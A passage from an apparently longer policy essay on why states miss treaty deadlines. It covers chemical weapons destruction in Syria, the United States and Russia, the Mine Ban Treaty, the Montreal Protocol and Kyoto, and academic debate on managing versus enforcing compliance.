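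Bashar al-Assad's government, which had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. By January 2026 the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 other sites might have been involved, and it planned to visit them all, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, 2026). Britain said the find disproved Assad's claim that he had no chemical weapons programme after 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*).

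The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 and approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared weapons at a site north of Damascus (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). In August its inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first destruction of chemical munitions they had verified in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that Russia, an ally of Assad, still disputes the evidence against his government and accuses the OPCW of dragging out the process.

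In November the head of the OPCW, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that inspectors had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition.

Verification in Syria failed the timely-detection rule. The OPCW suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but inspectors found the missing weapons only twelve years after Syria declared its stock, and only because the government had changed. The searches are also slow, partly because some sites are mined. OPCW teams had visited 23 sites by January 2026, roughly a year after the new government took over. At that pace, they would need more than four years to visit a hundred.

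## Why willing parties miss dates: the destruction of chemical weapons

Syria's government hid chemical weapons from inspectors. Russia and the United States declared theirs, more than 68,000 tonnes between them, and let inspectors watch the destruction. Even so, Russia finished ten years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline, and the United States finished even later.

The American delay had little to do with cheating. Congress ordered the Army to destroy the stockpile in 1985, more than seven years before the treaty opened for signature, because the weapons were obsolete. Some were also dangerous to keep. The M55 rocket, filled with nerve agent, tended to leak, and its ageing propellant could ignite by itself, according to *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The gain from keeping a weapon, G in the inequality for staged cuts,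 was therefore about zero. Russia's case is less clear. It destroyed everything it had declared, but the State Department judged that declaration incomplete in a 2001 report.

### The timetable and what became of it

The treaty's strictest timetable covers Category 1, weapons made with the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin. The verification annex published by the OPCW sets four dates, all counted from 29 April 1997. The American and Russian dates for the first three stages come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2004) and Kelle's *From Paper to Reality* (2007).

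| Share destroyed | Treaty date | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 April 2000 | Reached in September 1997 | Missed; reached in April 2003 |
| 20% | 29 April 2002 | Reached in July 2001 | Extended to 29 April 2007 |
| 45% | 29 April 2004 | Extended to December 2007 | Extended to 31 December 2009 |
| 100% | 29 April 2007 | Extended to 29 April 2012; finished on 7 July 2023 | Extended to 29 April 2012; finished in 2017 |

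The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy only 1 per cent of their stockpiles in the first three years, and 55 per cent in the last three. The negotiators wanted members to gain experience gradually and to feel secure throughout. For Russia, with 40,000 tonnes, the last stage came to 22,000 tonnes. The early stages therefore gave little warning of trouble. The United States met the first two deadlines early, largely because it had started destroying weapons in 1990, and then missed every later one.

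Members could ask for two kinds of extension. A member that expected to miss an early stage could ask for more time at least 180 days before the deadline, with a plan for reaching the next stage. The final date stayed the same, so the extension left less time for the later stages. A member that could not finish within ten years could ask for a single extension of the final date. It had to apply by 29 April 2006, explain the delay, submit a plan and report every 90 days. The extension had to be as short as possible and end by 29 April 2012.

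Russia asked for more time on the 1 per cent stage in November 1999, saying that economic difficulties had delayed construction. In May 2000 the members merged that stage with the next one, according to Brugger's *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia* (2000). Russia then had to destroy 8,000 tonnes by April 2002, but it did not open its first plant for these weapons, at Gorny, until December 2002. It had already drawn up a new plan in 2001, with dates of 2003, 2007, 2009 and 2012, which the members approved piece by piece between 2002 and 2006.

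On 10 April 2006 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, wrote to Congress that the country expected to have destroyed only 66 per cent of its stockpile by April 2012, according to Nguyen's *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline*. A defence official estimated that destruction would finish in 2017. Ten days after Rumsfeld's letter, the American ambassador to the OPCW said that his government would ask for an extension to 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed, but would not meet it.

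In December 2006 the members moved the final deadline to April 2012 for both countries. In return, both agreed to let members of the OPCW's Executive Council visit their plants from 2008. When the deadline was moved, American officials were already estimating that the United States would finish in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended*.

Russia kept 2012 as its target for destroying its chemical weapons until June 2010, when its delegates told other members that it would finish by 2015 (Horner, *Russia Revises Chemical Arms Deadline*). In December 2014 it changed the date to 2020 (Horner 2015, *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable*), and then finished three years early. The members had accepted in 2011 that both Russia and the United States would miss the 2012 deadline. *Train Wreck* (Koplow 2013) nevertheless called the delays a violation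 of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions.

### Plants that nobody had built

For half a century the United States got rid of old chemical weapons by burying them, burning them in open pits or dumping them at sea. The treaty forbids all three methods. A modern plant takes each weapon apart by machine, drains the chemical, and burns the chemical, the explosives and the metal in separate furnaces. Such plants take years to design, build and test.

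In February 1997, two months before the treaty took effect, the Army had two of its nine planned plants running and had destroyed 4 per cent of the stockpile, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997). Russia had no plant for Category 1 weapons. The United States had agreed to pay for one at Shchuch'ye, in Siberia, but construction did not begin until eleven years after the agreement.

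GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) divided the stock by the rate of destruction, as Kütt and Mian did for warheads. Russia had agreed to destroy all 32,500 tonnes of its nerve agent at Shchuch'ye, which could handle about 1,700 tonnes a year. At that rate, the work would take nineteen years from the planned opening in 2008 and end in 2027. To finish by April 2012, the plant would have had to destroy 9,100 tonnes a year.

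The State and Defense departments objected that Russia could build more plants, which it did. GAO found that in March 2006 Russia had destroyed about 3 per cent of its stockpile and still had five plants to build and run. By December 2014 it had destroyed 33,800 tonnes, or 85 per cent. Between those dates it destroyed roughly 3,700 tonnes a year, close to the average of 4,000 a year that the original deadline would have required, so most of the delay came before its plants opened.

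### The first American estimates

Each new forecast put the end of the American programme about as far away as the last one had, or further:

| Date of forecast | Expected finish | Years still to go | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | September 1994 | 9 | $1.7 billion |
| April 1991 | July 1999 | 8 | $6.5 billion |
| July 1995 | April 2004 | 9 | $11.9 billion |
| September 2001 | May 2011, with no date for two sites | 10 | $24 billion |
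| April 2006 | 2017 | 11 | $32 billion |
| December 2006 | 2023 | 17 | Not given |

The final cost was $42 billion, according to a New York Times figure cited by Task & Purpose, a military news site. That is about 25 times the first estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

In 1992, the treaty's negotiators settled on ten years for destroying chemical weapons. American law still required the Army to finish by July 1999, so ten years must have looked generous. By April 1993, three months after the treaty opened for signature, the Department of Defense (1993) had already based its budget request on finishing in 2003.

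The early forecasts failed because the Army planned on destruction rates it had never reached and left no time for problems. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991) found that the schedule assumed a rate almost double what the first plant, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, had achieved in tests. The schedule also made no allowance for a six-month shutdown that had already happened.

The tests took 31 months instead of 16, after an explosion in a furnace and jams on a conveyor. The Army had aimed to destroy 24 rockets an hour but reached 17 in testing. It lowered its plan to about 10, but the plant averaged seven from January 1994 to May 1995. At that pace, a year's work at the original target rate takes almost three and a half years.

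In 2001 the Pentagon revised the schedule based on experience at the two plants that had operated. It concluded that the old dates rested on "overly optimistic engineering estimates", according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003). Regulators had required slower burning, and crews had needed more time than expected to switch a plant from one type of weapon to another. Analysts also modelled the chance that each step would overrun, and added the most time to the operating phase. The revision delayed the finishing dates of six sites by 40 to 68 months.

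Frequent changes of management made things worse. Responsibility for the programme moved between the Pentagon and the Army three times after 1986, and in 2002 the programme manager's job was vacant for most of the year. GAO found that new officials tended to start their own initiatives and drop promises their predecessors had made to local communities.

### Neighbours, permits and transport

The American government promised the treaty's members a date that depended partly on state officials and on people living near the weapons.

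In 1988 the Army chose to burn the weapons where it stored them. It had considered moving them to one or two central plants, but the Army and many in Congress thought the risk of an accident on the way was too great. In 1997 GAO estimated that using fewer plants could save up to $2.6 billion in construction and operation, though transport and emergency planning would offset some of the saving. Public opposition to moving the weapons had grown by then. Burning them on site meant the Army needed permits in eight states, each with its own environmental rules.

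Permits consistently took longer than the Army planned. Its schedule for Anniston, Alabama, had one month of slack, but state officials expected to issue the permit about eight months late. Kentucky and Indiana required the Army to prove that burning the weapons would cause no acute or chronic harm. The Centers for Disease Control said proving this would take a 30-year study. A study that began in 1995 would have ended two years after the last weapon was destroyed.

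Many residents feared the smoke from burning the weapons. A campaigner told The Colorado Sun (2023) that the planned smokestack at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky was a mile from a middle school with more than 600 children. In its 1997 defence budget, Congress barred spending on new plants at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado, until 180 days after the Pentagon had reported on alternatives to burning. The two sites eventually used neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with chemicals. Both plants were still being designed in the spring of 2006.

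Neutralisation also led to disputes. The Army planned to send the caustic waste from its plant at Newport, Indiana, to New Jersey for treatment, but residents and some state governments objected. A defence official said that an on-site treatment plant could cost another $300 million and take up to four years.

The Army had destroyed about 90 per cent of the American stockpile by January 2012, when it finished at its last incineration site, in Utah. The remaining tenth, at Blue Grass and Pueblo, took until July 2023. Opposition to burning is a good explanation for those last eleven years.

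It explains much less of the delay before 2012. The site at Tooele, Utah, held 44 per cent of the stockpile, more than any other. Only 101 people lived within ten kilometres of it, compared with 44,054 around the Maryland site. In 1998 the Pentagon expected Tooele to finish in October 2003, but it took more than eight years longer.

The Army also caused some of the conflict itself. Craig Williams, who headed a citizens' commission at Blue Grass, told Rozei (*U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, 2023) that the main difficulty was getting the military to give up a technology it had chosen without public input. GAO reported in 1997 that the Army had worked well with residents on neutralisation at its Maryland and Indiana sites. If the Army had consulted the Kentucky residents before 1988, it might have settled on neutralisation sooner, though that method was not yet ready for assembled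 weapons.

### Russia's need for foreign money

By December 2003 foreign donors had obligated about $585 million for destroying Russia's weapons, and Russia had spent about $95 million. Germany equipped the plant at Gorny and was helping to pay for another at Kambarka. The United States took on Shchuch'ye because thieves could easily have carried off the shells and rockets there.

Foreign funding came with conditions, an arrangement that resembled the linked obligations in the North Korean deals. Congress required the defence secretary to certify that Russia had a practical plan for destroying its nerve agent, and American funding stopped for two years because Russia could not meet the conditions. The interruption helped raise the cost of the Shchuch'ye plant from $888 million to more than $1 billion.

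Congress had reason to be cautious. Russia had promised to destroy all its nerve agent at Shchuch'ye, but it had not said how or when it would move the weapons there, or what that would cost, and most of the other storage sites were more than 500 miles away. Russian officials worried about the cost and danger of transport, as the Americans had in 1988, and talked about building destruction plants at those sites instead.

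Work went slowly even when money was available. From October 2005, trouble with Russian subcontractors at Shchuch'ye cost the Pentagon more than $3 million a month, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006). Kizner, Russia's last site, later faced delays too. In 2014 a Russian general told visiting OPCW members that his government had moved money from Kizner to destroy complicated and expensive munitions elsewhere. New safety rules had delayed Kizner further.

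### Smaller stockpiles

Four countries with much smaller stockpiles declared them by 2004. India had about 1,000 tonnes, South Korea about 600, Libya nearly 24 and Albania 16. All four missed the April 2007 deadline, three of them by two years or less.

Albania found its weapons late and declared them only in 2003. It never asked for an extension of the final date because it expected to finish before the members could meet to consider one. The Executive Council therefore found it in technical non-compliance in March 2007, and Albania finished destroying its weapons that summer. South Korea had until the end of 2008 and India until April 2009, and both met those dates. By the end of 2006, India had destroyed around 70 per cent of its weapons and South Korea more than 80, compared with a little over 40 per cent for the United States.

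Less material meant fewer plants to build and fewer communities to persuade. It also meant that overestimating a plant's speed caused a shorter delay. A plant running at half its planned rate finishes a one-year job one year late and a ten-year job ten years late.

Libya missed the 2012 deadline, along with Russia and the United States, although its whole stockpile weighed less than one American site destroyed in a good week. It joined the treaty in 2004 and had destroyed nothing by the end of 2006. The members gave it until the end of 2010, but a civil war broke out in 2011, before Libya had finished.

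 Tooele averaged about 16 tons a week from its opening in 1996 to March 2004, stoppages included.

### Whether the deadline brought in money

Some American evidence supports the usual defence of the deadline, that it made governments pay for work they would otherwise have put off. Under *50 USC 1521*, the treaty's date became the legal deadline for destroying the stockpile once the United States ratified. In 2006 Colorado's two senators cited the deadline in a resolution urging the Pentagon not to slacken. The budget for Pueblo and Blue Grass was later set to rise from $427 million to $550 million in fiscal 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Army also destroyed about 90 per cent of the stockpile by the 2012 deadline, compared with the 66 per cent Rumsfeld had forecast.

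Other evidence points the other way. Congress had ordered the destruction and begun paying for it long before the treaty existed. In its 2005 budget request, when the 2007 deadline was already out of reach, the Pentagon moved $147 million from Pueblo and Blue Grass to other sites. In *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007), GAO advised the Army to link its interim goals to the treaty's deadlines, and it later recorded the advice as "Not Implemented" in its file on the report. The large funding increase for Pueblo and Blue Grass came when everyone knew the two sites would miss the 2012 deadline. By then Congress had set a separate deadline of 2017, which they also missed.

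Fear of theft probably raised more money for destroying Russia's chemical weapons than the treaty deadline did. The Group of Eight, a club of large industrial countries, launched its main funding effort in June 2002 to keep chemical weapons away from terrorists. The treaty's dates may have helped donors judge whether their money was having any effect, but the Americans who withheld funds did so because Russia lacked a plan.

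The deadline seems to have added some pressure to programmes that already had other reasons to exist, but it more clearly affected what governments had to disclose. The United States had to tell other members in 2006 that it would be late, and both countries then had to report every 90 days and admit visitors to their plants.

Deadline pressure could also have done harm. According to the Arms Control Association, Paul Walker of the environmental group Global Green USA argued that the most important goal was to avoid hurting anyone, whatever the date. He praised Russia's 2010 postponement for putting safety first.

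Russia's deadline to destroy 20 per cent of its chemical weapons by April 2007 did lead the members to relax a standard. Russia neutralised its weapons in a first phase and disposed of the resulting material in a second. It wanted the weapons counted as destroyed after the first phase, although the treaty requires destruction to be essentially irreversible and Russian officials conceded that the material could be turned back into weapons at great cost. The other members refused in 2003, but by early 2007 they were beginning to accept Russia's way of counting, which put it at about 16 per cent and within reach of meeting the deadline. Russia agreed to inspections of the second phase. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a country joining later could cite the precedent to keep munitions or chemicals.

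## What happens after a date is missed

When one party to an agreement misses a date, the others can give it more time, demand more reports and inspections, help pay for the work, withdraw some benefit of membership or impose sanctions. They usually begin with the mildest response, partly because they often need the late party to stay in the agreement. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced this problem in 2011, when Russia and the United States were about to miss their final deadline of 29 April 2012 and the treaty allowed no more time.

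### The 2011 decision on chemical weapons

The OPCW's Executive Council had three legal options, according to Asada's *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Members could amend the treaty. They could use Article XII to suspend a member's rights or take a serious case to the United Nations. Or they could rely on their annual conference's general power to decide any matter within the treaty's scope.

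Almost nobody wanted to change the treaty text. Two years earlier, Paul Walker of Global Green USA and an American official had explained in the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Lag on Chemical Arms Deadline* that if it were reopened, Iran could press for an end to export controls on some chemicals, and other states could ask for lighter monitoring of their chemical factories. Sanctions had little support either. An ambassador to the OPCW called them "counterproductive" in the Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline*, and Walker said the draft decision would avoid the words "violation" and "noncompliance".

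The members therefore used their general power. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) imposed no penalty. If the deadline passed with weapons still in storage, Russia, the United States and Libya would have to finish "in the shortest time possible" and accept several new duties:

- Each had to submit a plan with yearly amounts for every destruction plant and a planned completion date.
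- Each had to report at every regular session of the Executive Council and once a year to all members, including on what it was doing to solve problems.
- The OPCW's head would report separately, using what the inspectors had seen.
- Delegations would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years, and Libya every two years, to see the plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

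The states that missed the deadline chose their own new dates, which were December 2015 for Russia, December 2016 for Libya and September 2023 for the United States. They also had to keep paying for the destruction and for the inspectors who monitored it.

The vote on 1 December was 101 to 1, in an organisation that normally decides by consensus. Iran, which voted against, wanted the members to declare the missed deadline noncompliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short, firm time limit. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the treaty, said in the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline* that the members wanted to show that "such things do not go unnoticed" but had little desire to punish anyone. He thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons.

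Asada calls the arrangement an informal noncompliance procedure, because the convention has no formal one. Several environmental treaties do, and their procedures aim to bring a late member back on schedule without accusing it of wrongdoing. A member can report its own difficulties before it is in breach, and the others respond with a plan and regular reviews. The 2011 decision followed the same pattern. The United States had warned in 2006 that it would be late, the members acted five months before the deadline, and they accepted that the delay had nothing to do with the three countries' commitment to disarm. Asada took part in the last eighteen months of the convention's negotiations and recalled no discussion of such a procedure, perhaps because the negotiators thought the rules on extensions were enough. The arrangement also lacks the financial help that environmental treaties often provide.

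The new dates proved more realistic than the old ones, though Russia still missed its date by almost two years. The United States beat its date by about two months. Libya destroyed its last mustard gas in early 2014 and shipped its remaining chemicals to Germany in 2016. The decision probably did little to speed up the work, since the last American plants were still under construction and reporting could not get them built sooner, but it kept inspectors in the plants and all three countries in the treaty. Walker had warned in 2009 that a default would weaken Washington's position when it accused Iran or North Korea of breaking international law, and Iran did use the default against the United States.

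### The Mine Ban Treaty: one date without extensions, one with many

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty gives each member four years from the day the treaty binds it to destroy its stockpile of antipersonnel mines, and ten years to clear its mined land. The treaty allows no extension of the stockpile deadline. For clearance, a member can request up to ten more years, and can ask again when those run out.

Members have a much better record on stockpiles. Ninety-four states have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Two are past their deadlines, Greece since March 2008 and Ukraine since June 2010. Belarus and Turkey also missed the March 2008 deadline but finished years later. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the campaigners who pushed for the treaty, reports that Greece has cut its stock from about 1.57 million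 mines to 261,347, with several interruptions, and that Ukraine's stock of about 3.36 million has not changed since 2020. The members list both countries as non-compliant and urge them to present a plan with dates, but have imposed no penalty.

Clearance is slower because nobody knows exactly where the mines are. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five states had completed clearance between then and the autumn of 2025, according to the Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The Monitor counted 32 members that still had a clearance deadline, 26 of which had been working for twenty years or more. The members' own count of those with a deadline was 34, in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Croatia finished in March 2026, bringing the number of members that have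 cleared all their known mines to 32.

Fourteen states asked for more time in 2025, about two in five of those still clearing mines. In December the members granted Cambodia its third extension, to the end of 2030 (The Star's *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges* (2025)). Argentina asked for three more years although it has no mines to clear on land it controls. Its obligation concerns the Falkland Islands, which it claims but Britain governs. Britain declared the islands clear of mines in 2020.

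Some of these delays come from war or a lack of money, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) writes in *Clear mines* that several extensions would probably have been unnecessary if work had begun earlier or gone more efficiently. In 2024, nine states with clearance deadlines either released no land or reported nothing. Donors are also partly responsible because they concentrate on the worst-affected countries. Five of the twelve members with less than five square kilometres left to clear received no clearance money that year, although these are the countries where a modest grant would be most likely to end the obligation.

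The treaty's reporting rules are too weak to make up for easy extensions. Only 79 of the 163 members required to file a yearly report in 2025 had done so by the time of the progress report. If a state can get another five years without showing what it did with the last five, the new deadline puts little pressure on it.

The largest setback to the treaty came from members that had met their deadlines. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, all citing regional security, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. Finland and Poland had each destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty. Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year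 high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. It could not leave immediately, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Campaigners and several governments say the treaty does not allow suspension either. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, including three new members, one of them Lebanon.

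### The Montreal Protocol: a timetable that members tightened

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, has the best record of any large fixed timetable. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It needed only eleven ratifications, but the ratifying states had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption. This meant that no small country could block it alone, and that it could not take effect if all the large users stayed out.

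The protocol limited both production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. The baseline was each country's own figure for 1986. At first the members agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. They then replaced the timetable twice in five years:

| Timetable | Freeze | Ceilings, as a share of the baseline | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in Montreal, 1987 | 1989 | 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | None |
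| Agreed in London, 1990 | 1989 | 80% from 1993, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Agreed in Copenhagen, 1992 | 1989 | 25% from 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | 1999 | 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 | 2010 |

The members could move so quickly because the treaty allows adjustments. They can change the amounts and dates for a chemical already on the list by a decision at a meeting, and the change binds every member six months after formal notice, without new ratification. By contrast, the 1997 protocol that gave START II later dates needed approval from both countries' legislatures and never took effect. Adding a new chemical to the Montreal list still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

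Adjustments make it easy to change a timetable, and the members of the Montreal Protocol used them mainly to make dates earlier. By 1988 the evidence linking CFCs to the ozone hole over Antarctica had become much stronger, and DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making them. Substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than companies had predicted. In 2007 the members again moved a date, changing the deadline for ending a later group of chemicals in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. If the substitutes had failed, the members could have used the same procedure to delay the dates.

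Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year could follow the timetable ten years late. Their baseline was their average use from 1995 to 1997, so they were free to expand until then. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to bear costs for a problem richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion.

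The 1990 changes also linked the obligations of the two groups. If a developing country cannot comply because the fund has paid too little, it may notify the members, who must consider the matter before starting noncompliance proceedings against it.

#### Trade bans on outsiders

From 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Later rules covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state outside the treaty was exempt from the bans if it could show that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

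The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these bans were essential to the treaty's success because their force grew with membership. Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out and using CFCs, but loses 10 multiplied by the share of world trade inside the treaty. With 20 per cent of trade inside, it loses 2 and stays out. With 70 per cent inside, it loses 7 and joins. Each new member increases the loss from staying out, so once more than half of world trade is inside, the remaining countries have reason to join. Members then seldom have to impose the bans. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

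#### Russia's missed date

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's CFC factories and a collapsing economy, and could not meet the 1996 phase-out deadline. It asked for a grace period at a meeting in 1994. According to Asada, the protocol's ten-member Implementation Committee treated this request as a report by Russia on its own difficulties. The committee questioned Russia, then sent its recommendations to the meeting of all members in December 1995, a few weeks before the deadline.

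The members adopted the recommendations over Russia's objection. Russia had to supply a detailed plan and data, and could receive international help in return. The decision also in effect restricted its exports of the chemicals largely to other former Soviet states. By then, smugglers were selling large amounts of CFCs, some of them from Russian factories, in western countries, where the phase-out had raised prices.

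Russia was too rich to qualify for the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, another international fund, spent about $60 million to convert Russian users of the gases, and a group of donor governments paid roughly $20 million more to close the factories. Production stopped at the end of 2000, and in 2002 the members recorded that Russia was back in compliance. David Victor, a political scientist who studied the procedure in the late 1990s, attributed much of its effect to the money. The Global Environment Facility wanted the committee's approval before it paid, so Russia had a strong reason to answer the committee's questions.

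The members later handled dozens of developing countries that missed their dates in much the same way. A standard decision sets yearly targets for the country's return to compliance and treats it as a member in good standing as long as it meets them. The decision also includes a warning that the other members may stop supplying the country with the chemical if it falls behind. This treatment is lenient, but the country knows from the start what it risks by missing the new targets.

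Even this system missed a violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although nobody was supposed to be making it. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on producers, and emissions soon fell back. National reports had not revealed the violation, and its discovery depended on measurements of the air, which no government could falsify.

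### A penalty that a member could escape

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had one of the clearest penalties of any timetable. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their average greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period, so a country 100 million tonnes over would have 130 million tonnes less to emit. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits.

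Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were far above that level. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about $14 billion, mostly to buy permits from other countries. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could calculate its penalty.

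The penalty depended on the offender's cooperation, since it applied only to a country that stayed in the treaty and accepted a limit for the next period. The Montreal trade bans did not need such cooperation, because a country that left would have faced them at once as an outsider. The Iran nuclear deal's snapback procedure also let other governments impose the penalty.

### Management or enforcement

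Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former air force official, made the case for lenient treatment in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments generally try to keep their treaties. A government that has spent years negotiating a text has usually shaped it to suit its interests, and following the rule takes less effort than weighing the pros and cons each time. Officials also feel bound by their country's promises.

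Chayes and Chayes argued that missed obligations usually have causes other than a decision to cheat. The wording may be unclear, or the government may lack the money, staff or control over private companies that it needs. Some treaties also require changes that take years, so a check partway through shows a shortfall that will later disappear. They also argued that sanctions are expensive for the states that impose them and don't help when a government is unable to comply. They preferred to manage the problem through open reporting, technical and financial help, and steady pressure on the late government to explain itself.

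George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high and that governments rarely use sanctions, but thought this might only show that most treaties require little. They defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. If a country that would have cut its missiles by 45 per cent signs a treaty to cut them by 50 per cent, the depth is 5 percentage points.

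Deeper promises give a party more to gain by breaking them, so the expected punishment has to grow as well:

chance of punishment × size of punishment ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose each point of a treaty's depth is worth 2 to a country that cheats, and the country has an even chance of being caught and punished. At a depth of 5 it gains 10 by cheating, so a punishment of 20 is enough to deter it. At a depth of 40 the punishment would have to be 160. Downs and his colleagues concluded that evidence from shallow treaties, where both the temptation to cheat and the punishment are small, is a poor guide to deep ones.

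The American programme to destroy its chemical weapons supports Chayes and Chayes on the cause of delay, since suspending the country's vote at the OPCW would not have sped up its furnaces or permits. The case is weaker evidence about deep cooperation, because the United States had decided to destroy the weapons anyway. The Moscow Treaty, which the United States and Russia both kept without any enforcement, was even shallower, at least for the United States.

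The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better. Giving up mines was a fairly small sacrifice for Finland and Poland while they expected peace. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines more valuable to them, so the same promise became much deeper, and the treaty had no way to enforce it. Reports and technical help would not have changed their minds. An enforcement provision might not have either, since they thought their survival could be at stake.

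Supporters of both the managerial and enforcement views of compliance can cite Russia's CFC factories as evidence. Russia lacked the means to close them on time and did so once others paid, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But the payments had conditions, and the export limits were imposed against Russia's will, which fits the enforcement view. The two views may be describing the same bargain here, because the threat of losing the money also works as a punishment.

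The same protocol also covers methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Industrialised countries were due to end most uses by 2005, but substitutes for some crops were poor, and the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its baseline. The institutions and members were the same as for CFCs. The only difference was that methyl bromide was harder to give up, so the members loosened the commitment.

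The enforcement argument has its own weakness. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can call any treaty shallow after its members have kept it. The timetable can also change a treaty's depth. In 1987 a 50 per cent cut in CFCs looked costly. The dates and the trade bans together assured chemical companies of a market for substitutes, and once companies had developed them, a total ban was cheap. The later cuts were shallow probably in part because the earlier ones had been credible.

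### Who signs, and who stays

High compliance can also be a selection effect, since governments tend to agree to deadlines they already expect to meet. Suppose 60 of 100 countries plan to give up a weapon within ten years with or without a treaty, and only these 60 join a treaty with a ten-year deadline. If 55 of them finish on time, the compliance rate is 92 per cent, even though the treaty changed nobody's behaviour.

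Jana von Stein tested for this effect in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were much more likely to leave those payments free. Von Stein compared governments' behaviour both before and after they accepted the rule, and concluded that much of the difference came from which governments chose to accept it.

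The Mine Ban Treaty has the same problem. The countries that expected to need mines most did not take on a deadline. The treaty's members have destroyed 55 million mines, but Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States never joined. The Landmine Monitor estimated in 2025 that these five held about 45 million mines, including some 26.5 million in Russia.

The members most likely to miss a date can leave an agreement before then, so selection continues after signing. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, nine of them by buying permits from others or using similar arrangements. The count excluded the United States, which never ratified, and Canada, which had left, and these two countries had the widest gaps between emissions and targets.

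Governments can also misjudge which dates they will meet. Those that did not want to disarm stayed out of the treaty, but the United States joined and overestimated how quickly its furnaces could destroy its chemical weapons.

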